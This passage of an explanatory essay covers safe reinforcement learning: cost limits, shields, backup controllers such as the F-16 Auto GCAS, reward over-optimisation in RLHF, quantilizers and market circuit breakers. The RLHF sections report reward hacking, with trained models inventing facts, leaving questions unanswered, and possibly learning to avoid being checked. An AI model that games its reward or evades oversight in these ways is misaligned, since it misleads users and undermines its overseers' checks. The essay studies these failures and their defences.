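When cost and reward conflict, an agent that maximises reward will incur as much cost as the limit allows. CPO's designers present it as a success that the cost settles almost exactly at the limit, but any change that then raises the average cost even slightly will break the limit. Training with a lower limit leaves a margin, but in the crowded warehouse the designer would have needed to train for an average of 0.8 to stay within 4.

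Benchmark scores give little indication of how large these effects are. Safety Gym creates a new layout for every episode, so its agents face layouts they have not seen before. But all the layouts come from the same random process, and Ray and colleagues did not hold out a different kind for testing. They left transfer as an open problem and suggested training agents on the easier version of a task, then moving them to the version with more hazards. Yuan, Hall and colleagues' *safe-control-gym* (2021) provides tools for testing changed dynamics, with repeatable disturbances to a robot's controls, sensor readings and inertia.

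In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained with an ordinary multiplier stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its violations then rose sharply because the multiplier was still too small to restrain the new behaviour. During training, the multiplier could still adjust in response. After training, the robot normally follows its learned policy without further use of the multiplier, so the multiplier would not correct a similar violation if one occurred.

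*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents whose penalty multiplier continues to adjust during deployment. A ceiling on the multiplier keeps the penalty from overwhelming the task reward. The researchers set this ceiling by testing a range of fixed multipliers and choosing the largest up to which the agent still earned more than 75% of the reward it earned with no penalty. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the ceiling, within three episodes in most environments. Adjusting the multiplier lets the agent respond to new conditions, but the multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit, so it can't prevent the first violations.

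## Shields and backup controllers

A shield checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect and blocks or replaces any that are too risky. It keeps working after training, whatever the agent has learned. But unlike constrained reinforcement learning, it needs a model of how the environment responds to each action.

### Computing the risk of an action

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the construction step by step. The designer models the environment as a Markov decision process, leaving out whatever has no bearing on safety, and states a safety property, such as "the robot never falls into the pit". A program called a model checker then computes the risk of every action a in every situation s:

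$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V_{\min}(s')$$

P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. V_min(s′) is the probability of eventually breaking the safety property if the agent behaves as safely as possible from s′ on. The shield blocks any action whose risk is above a threshold δ.

Suppose a warehouse floor two lanes wide runs beside a pit. The inner lane is safe. In the outer lane, each forward move has a 1% chance of tipping the robot into the pit, but the robot can safely step sideways into the inner lane. Three consecutive cells of the outer lane are icy. A robot that moves onto the ice slides across all three, with a 1% chance of falling at each.

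The model checker works backwards from the last icy cell, where the risk is 0.01 because a robot that gets past it can step inwards. The risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199 at the middle cell and 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0199 ≈ 0.0297 at the first.

| Position | Action | Risk | Permitted at δ = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner lane | Forward | 0 | Yes |
| Outer lane | Step inwards | 0 | Yes |
| Outer lane | Forward on dry floor | 1% | Yes |
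| Outer lane | Forward onto the ice | 2.97% | No |

A pre-shield removes blocked actions before the agent chooses, so the learning algorithm must accept a restricted list of actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely, then replaces any blocked choice with a permitted action. This works with any learning algorithm, but the replacement can bias what the agent learns from the resulting reward. If every available action exceeds the risk threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield permits the least risky one.

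They tested pre-shields in MiniGridSafe, their collection of small grid worlds. In one, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Agents without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but were still falling into the lava at the end of training. In a second world, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary that patrolled a fixed route. A shield with a threshold of zero, which assumed the adversary would always make the worst possible move, let the agent learn the task quickly, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture.

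Both worlds are well suited to shielding because they are small and the software generates the shield's model directly from the grid, which makes the model exact. The model checker has to list every situation individually, so it cannot handle most realistic environments unless someone finds a much simpler model that still captures the danger.

### From one step to a whole run

The shield with δ = 0.01 permits every forward move on the dry part of the outer lane. If the robot makes 100 of them, its chance of falling is

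$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Each risk in the table is correct if the robot behaves as safely as possible after that one move. But a robot that prioritizes speed makes another risky move instead, and the shield permits that one too.

The simplest remedy is to divide a limit for the whole run among its steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves that the run stays within its limit if the step limits add up to no more than the run's limit, provided the shield computes the risks correctly and a safe enough backup exists at the start. With a limit of 5% over 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%. The shield then blocks every forward move in the outer lane, although five such moves would carry a total risk of only 4.9%. For runs with no fixed end, the step limits have to shrink. One suggested series gives the first step 61% of the total and the hundredth 0.006%.

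A running budget wastes less because the shield subtracts the risk the agent takes at each step and carries the rest forward. This would let the robot make its five moves and then keep it in the inner lane. A more elaborate method, ProbShield, also divides the remaining budget among the possible next situations. In theory this preserves the best safe policy, but it gives the agent more to learn. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two methods on four tasks with known dynamics, and their simpler method earned more reward on all four.

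Even with an exact model, a shield can't always enforce a limit on risk without interfering with robots that would have stayed within it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot through one of two doors. Behind each door are a safe route and a route that always ends in the pit, and the robot's overall chance of falling must not exceed 50%. A robot that would take the deadly route behind only one of the doors falls half the time, which is acceptable. A robot that would take it behind both doors always falls. Once a robot has gone through the left door and turned towards the pit, the shield has no information about what it would have done behind the right one. Blocking the move could therefore interfere with an acceptable robot, but allowing such moves behind both doors would permit a robot that always falls.

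Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of an unsafe outcome, there is an environment with five states in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave alone every agent that already respects it. When the limit is zero, a classical shield, which permits only the safest actions, does both.

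Their solution is less permissive but keeps the guarantee. They start with a classical shield and go through a log of the agent's past choices. They add a choice to the shield's permitted set only if the worst agent that the enlarged shield would allow still respects the limit for the whole run. In the example, the shield allows the first deadly route in the log but not the second, so the order of the log affects what the agent may do later.

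The researchers compared this method with others on agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each pair of figures in the table gives the probability of failure over a run, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield permitted.

| Task and limit | No shield | Classical shield | Threshold on each action | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
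| Drone delivery, 20% | 24% | 0%, 21% | 24%, 100% | 20%, 66% |
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 1%, 79% |

The threshold on each action either blocked as much as the classical shield or blocked nothing. In the power-management task, it allowed 48 times the permitted risk. The shields built from logs used all the permitted risk on these tasks, which let them permit ten times as many actions in the corridor but hardly any more in power management. They also used up to about 400 megabytes of memory, because whether an action is permitted depends on the history before it, and the shield has to store those histories. For a drone that moved at random, these shields permitted no more than the classical shield.

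### Uncertain probabilities

All of these guarantees hold only if the probabilities in the model are correct. In practice somebody has to estimate them, and using a plain average is dangerous when accidents are rare. If the true chance of falling is 1% per move, there is a 37% chance that 100 test moves include no falls. A shield based on such a test would treat the outer lane as perfectly safe.

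In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimated probability with a range that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then computes risk using the worst value in each range. It keeps a risk budget for the rest of the run and permits a choice only if the worst-case expected budget needed afterwards does not exceed the current budget.

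This limits the robot's freedom of action, but more data loosens the limit. Suppose the rate measured in tests always equals the true rate of 1%, and the robot has a budget of 5% for the run.

| Test data for forward moves | 95% range for the chance of falling | Moves permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fall in 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0 |
| 10 falls in 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 2 |
| 100 falls in 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 4 |
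| Exact rate known | 1% | 5 |

A real model has many probabilities, and the designer wants all their ranges to be correct at the same time, so each range has to be wider than in this table.

Experiments on a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a version of Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each situation, showed the same pattern. In one Pacman variant, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. As the samples grew, reward approached that of a shield with the exact model. Shields based on plain averages often earned good rewards but frequently missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a low failure rate, so the evidence for the robust shield is mainly its proof.

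The proof covers only environments whose true probabilities lie inside the ranges. If an oil spill raises the chance of falling to 3%, the shield still permits four moves for the robot tested on 10,000, and the robot's risk is 11.5% instead of at most 5%. The ranges account for limited sampling but not for later changes to the floor. No number of samples can completely rule out an event that never occurred in testing, so the researchers assume either that they know which transitions are possible or that any existing transition has a minimum probability. A novel situation can break either assumption, and the shield would go on permitting actions as before.

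ProSh, the earlier method from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, has no model at all. A neural network called a critic learns to estimate the lowest cost the agent could still achieve after each action. When the agent's plans exceed its remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. If the critic's error is never larger than Δ, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by at most

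$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

For Δ = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, this allowance is 20, whereas the cost limits in the tests were 5 and 10. ProSh did better in the tests than this loose bound suggests. It stayed under the cost limit throughout training on two tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps on two tasks that involved driving in circles. On the two hardest tasks, which had hazards around a goal, its average cost stayed within or close to the limit, but it earned somewhat less reward than less safe methods. Like constrained training, ProSh limits only the expected cost, and its critic is a neural network, with the problems that such networks have outside their training range.

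### What to do instead

A shield that blocks an action must supply another, and the replacement affects whether the agent can still finish its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid and then put new obstacles across the route it had learned. Without a shield, the agent drove into them. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping prevented the collision but left the agent standing in front of the obstacle indefinitely.

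If the learned route is about to become unsafe, their own shield looks ahead by simulating moves from nearby cells with the safety check switched on. It updates a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates and uses that copy to choose the next move. Looking one step ahead was enough to find a way round, on average 6% longer than the shortest path. Looking two steps ahead cut the excess to 5% but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. The stopping shield did best in another test, where waiting happened to be right because a closed gate opened at the third step.

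The shield in these tests had correct information about the new obstacles, and only the agent's learned behavior was out of date. The experiment therefore shows that a shield can protect an agent in a situation that is new to the agent. This is much harder when the shield also lacks correct information about the situation.

For a moving machine, the alternative is usually a complete backup controller. Goodall's recovery-based shield simulates what would happen if the agent took its proposed action and a simple backup controller then took over. It permits the action only if the simulated path stays safe, with a margin for uncertainty, and ends in a region that the backup is known never to leave. The simulation uses an environment model learned from experience, and some accidents occurred early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate. By the end of training there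 were no accidents, although the agent's policy was still unsafe without the shield.

The backup limits what the agent can achieve. On a task that required balancing a pole while moving a cart at a set speed, the shielded agent scored 31, compared with 152 for constrained policy optimisation, which was safe in 98% of runs. With a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at all 1,000 steps. The robot never fell and collected the full reward for staying upright, but it got nothing for moving forward. The backup was a linear controller, and the region where it was known to be safe was too small for hopping. The theoretical guarantee was also fairly weak here, because a tolerance of 0.0001 per step adds up to 10% over 1,000 steps.

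Goodall and Belardinelli trace shielding back to the Simplex architecture, a design for runtime assurance. It has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that switches between them. The capable controller can be a neural network of any size, because the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the backup, which are small enough to analyse.

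The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover, so it needs a reliable estimate of what the backup can do. The cars that braked on black ice crashed because that estimate was wrong. Switching earlier gives the backup more room to recover but causes more false trips.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has had a backup controller of this kind in service since 2014, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's satellite position with a digital map of the terrain. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* reports that the system warns the pilot of an imminent impact, takes control if the pilot does not respond, and then hands control back. The pilot can override the system.

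Avoiding ground collisions suits a backup controller unusually well because the ground doesn't move, the terrain is mapped, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Engineers could also test the backup directly, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flights.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots (*Auto GCAS*). One survivor was a trainee who had lost consciousness under high acceleration and could not have responded to a warning (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

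These numbers are plausible given the earlier accident rate. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) reports 34 such F-16 crashes and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 crashes a year. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft saved by July 2020, about 1.7 a year, while the Air Force was still fitting the system to its fleet. AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. The list of saves can't confirm that figure because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

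Its model does not cover other kinds of accident. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses, so even a perfect version would not prevent a quarter of the deaths and most of the losses. Preventing collisions between aircraft requires a second system, which the same team has developed and combined with the first.

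The number of saves also leaves out how often Auto GCAS takes control needlessly. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a monitor that stepped in early would interrupt them constantly, and they would probably start to override it. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when a collision would otherwise occur. To meet that requirement, the system has to wait. In the first save, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes, it pulled an F-16 out of a strafing dive a split second before impact. Acting so late keeps needless activations rare, but it leaves very little room for error in the map or the aircraft's position.

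## Limits on how far a learned reward is pursued

Shields and cost limits require somebody to define what is unsafe. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer from a language model, so developers usually train a reward model to score answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to match their preferences. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, which are a proxy for the quality people want.

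A reward model's scores are fairly accurate for answers similar to the ones people compared in its training data. But an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it, and searching harder for high scores finds more overrated answers, a problem called reward over-optimisation. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces it mainly to errors among the top-scoring answers. A proxy reward that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly soon came close to the best possible results.

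### A peak in true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of how optimising a learned reward affects true quality, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they defined true quality as the score from one large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons. They then optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With more optimisation, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

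If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one, the gain in true score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at a/b, so at four times the ideal divergence the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the same factor is e², or about 7.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

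### The KL penalty

The usual limit is a penalty on divergence from a reference model π₀, normally the language model as it was before this stage of training. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where r(y) is the proxy reward for answer y. The divergence takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become and averages it over the new model's answers. A model that always gives an answer the reference model gave 2% of the time has a divergence of log 50, or 3.9.

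Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives the best policy:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model for the same difference in reward. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the rare third answer scores highest despite being the worst.

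| β | Divergence | Share of third answer | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Training first shifts answers from the second to the first, which is a real improvement, and only later towards the third. Developers can't see the turning point in the proxy reward, so they have to find a good β by trial. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used β values from 0.005 to 0.1 for four small models.

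In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. Changing the penalty's coefficient did not change the true score at a given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on other training settings.

How far it is safe to go also depends on how much data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true qualities of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain can't exceed

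$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain did grow roughly as the square root of log M. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted ready-made answers instead of training a language model. Reinforcement learning uses up far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget from these tests would not carry over to it.

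Recent measurements with actual training look better than the 2022 curve, at least on average. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models for 600 steps with β = 0.005, and used two larger reward models to score true quality. By those scores, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in true quality, but true quality levelled off instead of collapsing. It fell from its peak by at most 0.007 standard deviations with β at 0.01 or 0.05, and by 0.067 with β at 0.001.

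Some specific behaviours still became much worse. One proxy rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and models trained on it invented far less but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

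*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed proxy but does not repair the proxy. It also points to large training runs that succeeded without any KL penalty, including one whose rewards came from fixed rules. Staying close to the reference model may even increase reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward, later in training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data can have this effect once the model starts learning from its own new answers.

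### Heavy-tailed errors

A small divergence guarantees little if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at a divergence close to zero, with no gain in true quality. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so huge values are less rare than they would be in an exponential distribution.

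Suppose the reference model's average score is 0, and the chance that an error lifts an answer's score above t is p = 1/t³. A new policy copies the reference model, except that it draws a share α = 10/t of its answers from those scoring above t. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever t is, and the divergence is

$$\alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

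The last column of the table gives the divergence if the scores instead follow a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 5,000,000 |

In the last row, 99,999 of every 100,000 answers come from the reference model, so true quality has hardly changed. With normally distributed errors, the divergence would be too large for any training run.

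The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in open reward models and found little sign of them. One model's scores for 16,000 generated answers were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.4.

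If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty provably raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no ceiling. But real errors don't seem to be independent, since the true scores in the 2022 experiments should otherwise have kept rising. Suppose the reward model makes large errors on answers of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers that the model happens to overrate, even if its errors are normally distributed and average zero. Light tails therefore rule out the easiest way of exploiting a reward model, but not over-optimisation in general.

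### Bounded rewards and early stopping

A cap on the reward removes the heavy tail. In the three-answer example, a cap of 0.54 gives the first and third answers the same reward. The KL penalty then keeps those two in the reference model's proportions of 49 to 2, however small β is. As β shrinks, average quality approaches 0.88, which is higher than in any row of the table. A cap of 0.60 would leave the third answer ahead, and a developer who doesn't know which answers are overrated has no obvious way to choose between the two caps.

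Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use a smooth bound instead. They subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and pass the difference through a sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

A score 5 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.993 and one 10 points above gets 0.99995, so extreme scores add little reward. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, however, so an overrated answer still gets slightly more reward than a good one.

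The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter model on each version of the reward, and another AI model compared the trained model's answers with those from before reinforcement learning. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% |
| Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 61% |
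| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 71% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits depended on the mean and spread of recent scores, so they rose along with the scores. In a separate test, fixed ceilings reduced the hacking, as did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1.

The sigmoid mainly makes early stopping easier, and it did little to improve the best model found during training. On a second dataset, the small model's win rate under the raw reward began to fall after about 10,000 steps, but a larger model began to exploit the reward model after only 1,500. Training on the raw reward works nearly as well if it is stopped in time, but finding that moment requires repeated checks of true quality. With the sigmoid, the reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so the plateau could signal when to stop. Fu and colleagues also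 tested a model that never collapsed even on the raw reward, so the benefit varies between models.

Bounding the reward is harmful when extreme values reflect real outcomes. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if its designer clips profits and losses.

### Several reward models

An overrated answer is less likely to fool several reward models at once, unless they share the same error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of models. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

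$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than 2.

Disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they all share, as with the ensembles of networks that all extrapolated in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting shared errors requires a judgement from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about the errors.

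Wang and colleagues tested outside checks during training by replacing the proxy reward with the true score for a random share of answers and penalizing the overrated ones. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare, heavy penalties barely helped. They also tried checking only answers that one proxy scored much higher than another. A small excess of answers then appeared just below the threshold for a check, which may be an early sign that models learn to avoid being checked.

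### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to agents that maximise expected reward, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as what a person would probably do, ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. This limits how much likelier each action can become than it is under γ.

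Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the probability multiplies each remaining action's probability by at most 1/q. If c(a) is the unknown harm from action a, and is never negative, the expected harm is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. If one trusted action in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses a catastrophe at most once in 10,000 decisions. Its divergence from γ is at most log 100, or 4.6. A KL limit of 4.6 by itself would allow a policy to choose the catastrophe 38% of the time, because it restricts only an average of logarithms. Best-of-n sampling has a guarantee like the quantilizer's, since it can choose an action only after drawing it, which makes the action at most n times likelier.

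The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. A reference language model may not be good enough, since those tested by Wang and colleagues invented facts in 83% and 95% of cases, and a bound of ten times 83% exceeds 100%, so it limits nothing. The result also depends on q. In the three-answer example, average quality is 0.88 at q = 0.51 and 0.80 at q = 0.1, and q = 0.02 always selects the overrated answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of this pattern, in which lowering q seems to improve performance until a possibly sudden failure.

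The bound also covers only one decision at a time. If a harm requires a particular sequence of ten choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each step could make it up to 10¹⁰ times more likely. Quantilizing once over whole plans limits the increase to a factor of 10, but requires a trusted distribution over plans.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also fails if the unstated part of the goal can include unlimited benefits. The trusted actions might then look harmless on average only because large benefits offset large harms, and the quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits.

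Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a misleading reward. They beat, on all three, agents that maximised that reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation of the recorded human play on a hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The pinball data covered 380 games, so the top tenth was 38 games, which may have been too few to learn from.

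## How trading halts and pre-trade limits work

In a stock market, programs from many firms respond to each other's trades, and nobody can retrain or shield them all. Exchanges therefore limit the market itself, mainly by halting trading when prices move too far. Trading firms also check orders against their own limits before the orders reach an exchange.

### From the 1987 crash to limits on single stocks

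On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading US shares, fell by 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady commission, described a feedback loop. Some large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling more as prices fall, often in futures (contracts to trade at a set price later). Their selling pushed prices down, which led them to sell more, and other traders sold in anticipation. Over four trading days only 3% of US shares changed hands, but the Dow fell by 31%. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, notes that later studies have questioned how much portfolio insurance contributed.

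The commission recommended circuit breakers, its term for trading halts and similar limits. A pause gives firms time to settle their debts and confirm that everyone is solvent. It also gives buyers time to notice that shares have become cheap. A known limit on selling also discourages strategies, such as portfolio insurance, that work only if investors can always sell huge amounts quickly.

A halt keeps investors from selling, but the commission argued that trading breaks down in violent markets even without one. In 1987, communication systems jammed and the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system clogged up. The order system's failure made things worse, because traders could no longer profit by buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. The futures lost those buyers, and their low prices put more pressure on shares. The commission concluded that a halt has to cover shares,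 futures and options together.

The threshold for a halt was hard to choose. The first proposal, in 1988, was to halt trading if the Dow fell by 250 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. But a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as the index rises. The 508-point fall in 1987 was 22.6%, while the 554-point fall that first tripped the halt, in October 1997, was only 7.2%. Connault (2020), in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*, reports a consensus that this was a false trip, after which the first threshold was changed to 10%. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by 9.2% without tripping a halt, and this time the consensus was that a halt would have helped. The first threshold is now 7%.

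The 2010 event, known as the Flash Crash, also led to limits on single stocks, because index thresholds could not prevent extreme price moves in individual securities. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, yet the main indices closed only about 3% down.

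A different limit did trigger that day, when an automatic check paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 pm. Prices then stabilised and began to recover (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. The timing is consistent with this, but a single event can't show whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

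### The rules as algorithms

Each of these rules reads an input, compares it with a threshold, acts, and later lets trading restart.

| Rule | Input | Threshold | Action | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 index, every second | 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous close | Stop trading in all US shares | After 15 minutes at 7% or 13%, next day at 20% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | Best buying and selling prices for one stock | Usually 5% or 10% from the recent average price | Block trades beyond the limit, then pause the stock if it stays there | Auction after five minutes or more |
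| Korean index halt | KOSPI share index | More than 8% below the previous close | Stop trading in KOSPI shares | After 20 minutes |
| Korean "sidecar" | KOSPI 200 index futures | A 5% move that lasts a minute | Suspend program trading | After five minutes |
| Daily price limit | Price of one futures contract | A fixed distance from a reference price | Block trades beyond the limit | No pause, but new limits the next day |

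The first two levels of the US market-wide halt apply only before 3:25 pm, and each level can trip only once a day. During the halt, the exchanges accept orders without matching them. Each stock then reopens with an auction, held at the single price that allows the most shares to trade. Connault's example is a large technology fund on 9 March 2020. Just before the auction, the highest offer to buy was $205 and the lowest offer to sell was $187, and about 25,000 shares on each side could trade at $193.

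Traders without an exchange's own data feed saw almost none of this, because the public feed carries hardly any updates during a halt. This weakens the argument that a pause gives everyone time to evaluate the market.

Korea's index halt works in much the same way. It tripped for the ninth time in 2026 when technology shares fell sharply (The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes*). The sidecar is milder because it stops only program trading, in which computers send orders for whole baskets of shares. It keeps a sudden move in futures from spreading to shares. However, it also cuts the link between the two markets for five minutes, and the Brady commission blamed the failure of that link for part of the damage in 1987.

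Daily price limits are older than any of these halts. Kodres explains that futures exchanges used them to restrict how much a losing trader could owe in one day. They resemble clipping, because the market stays open but no trade can happen beyond the limit. Suppose corn trades at $4.00 with a daily limit of 30 cents, and news of a huge harvest makes it worth $3.20. Hardly anyone will buy at $3.70 on the first day or at $3.40 on the second, so sellers may have to wait until the third. The limit also needs updating, and for corn the exchange recalculates it twice a year from average prices over 45 days, according to StoneX's *Limit up limit down*.

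### A $100 stock

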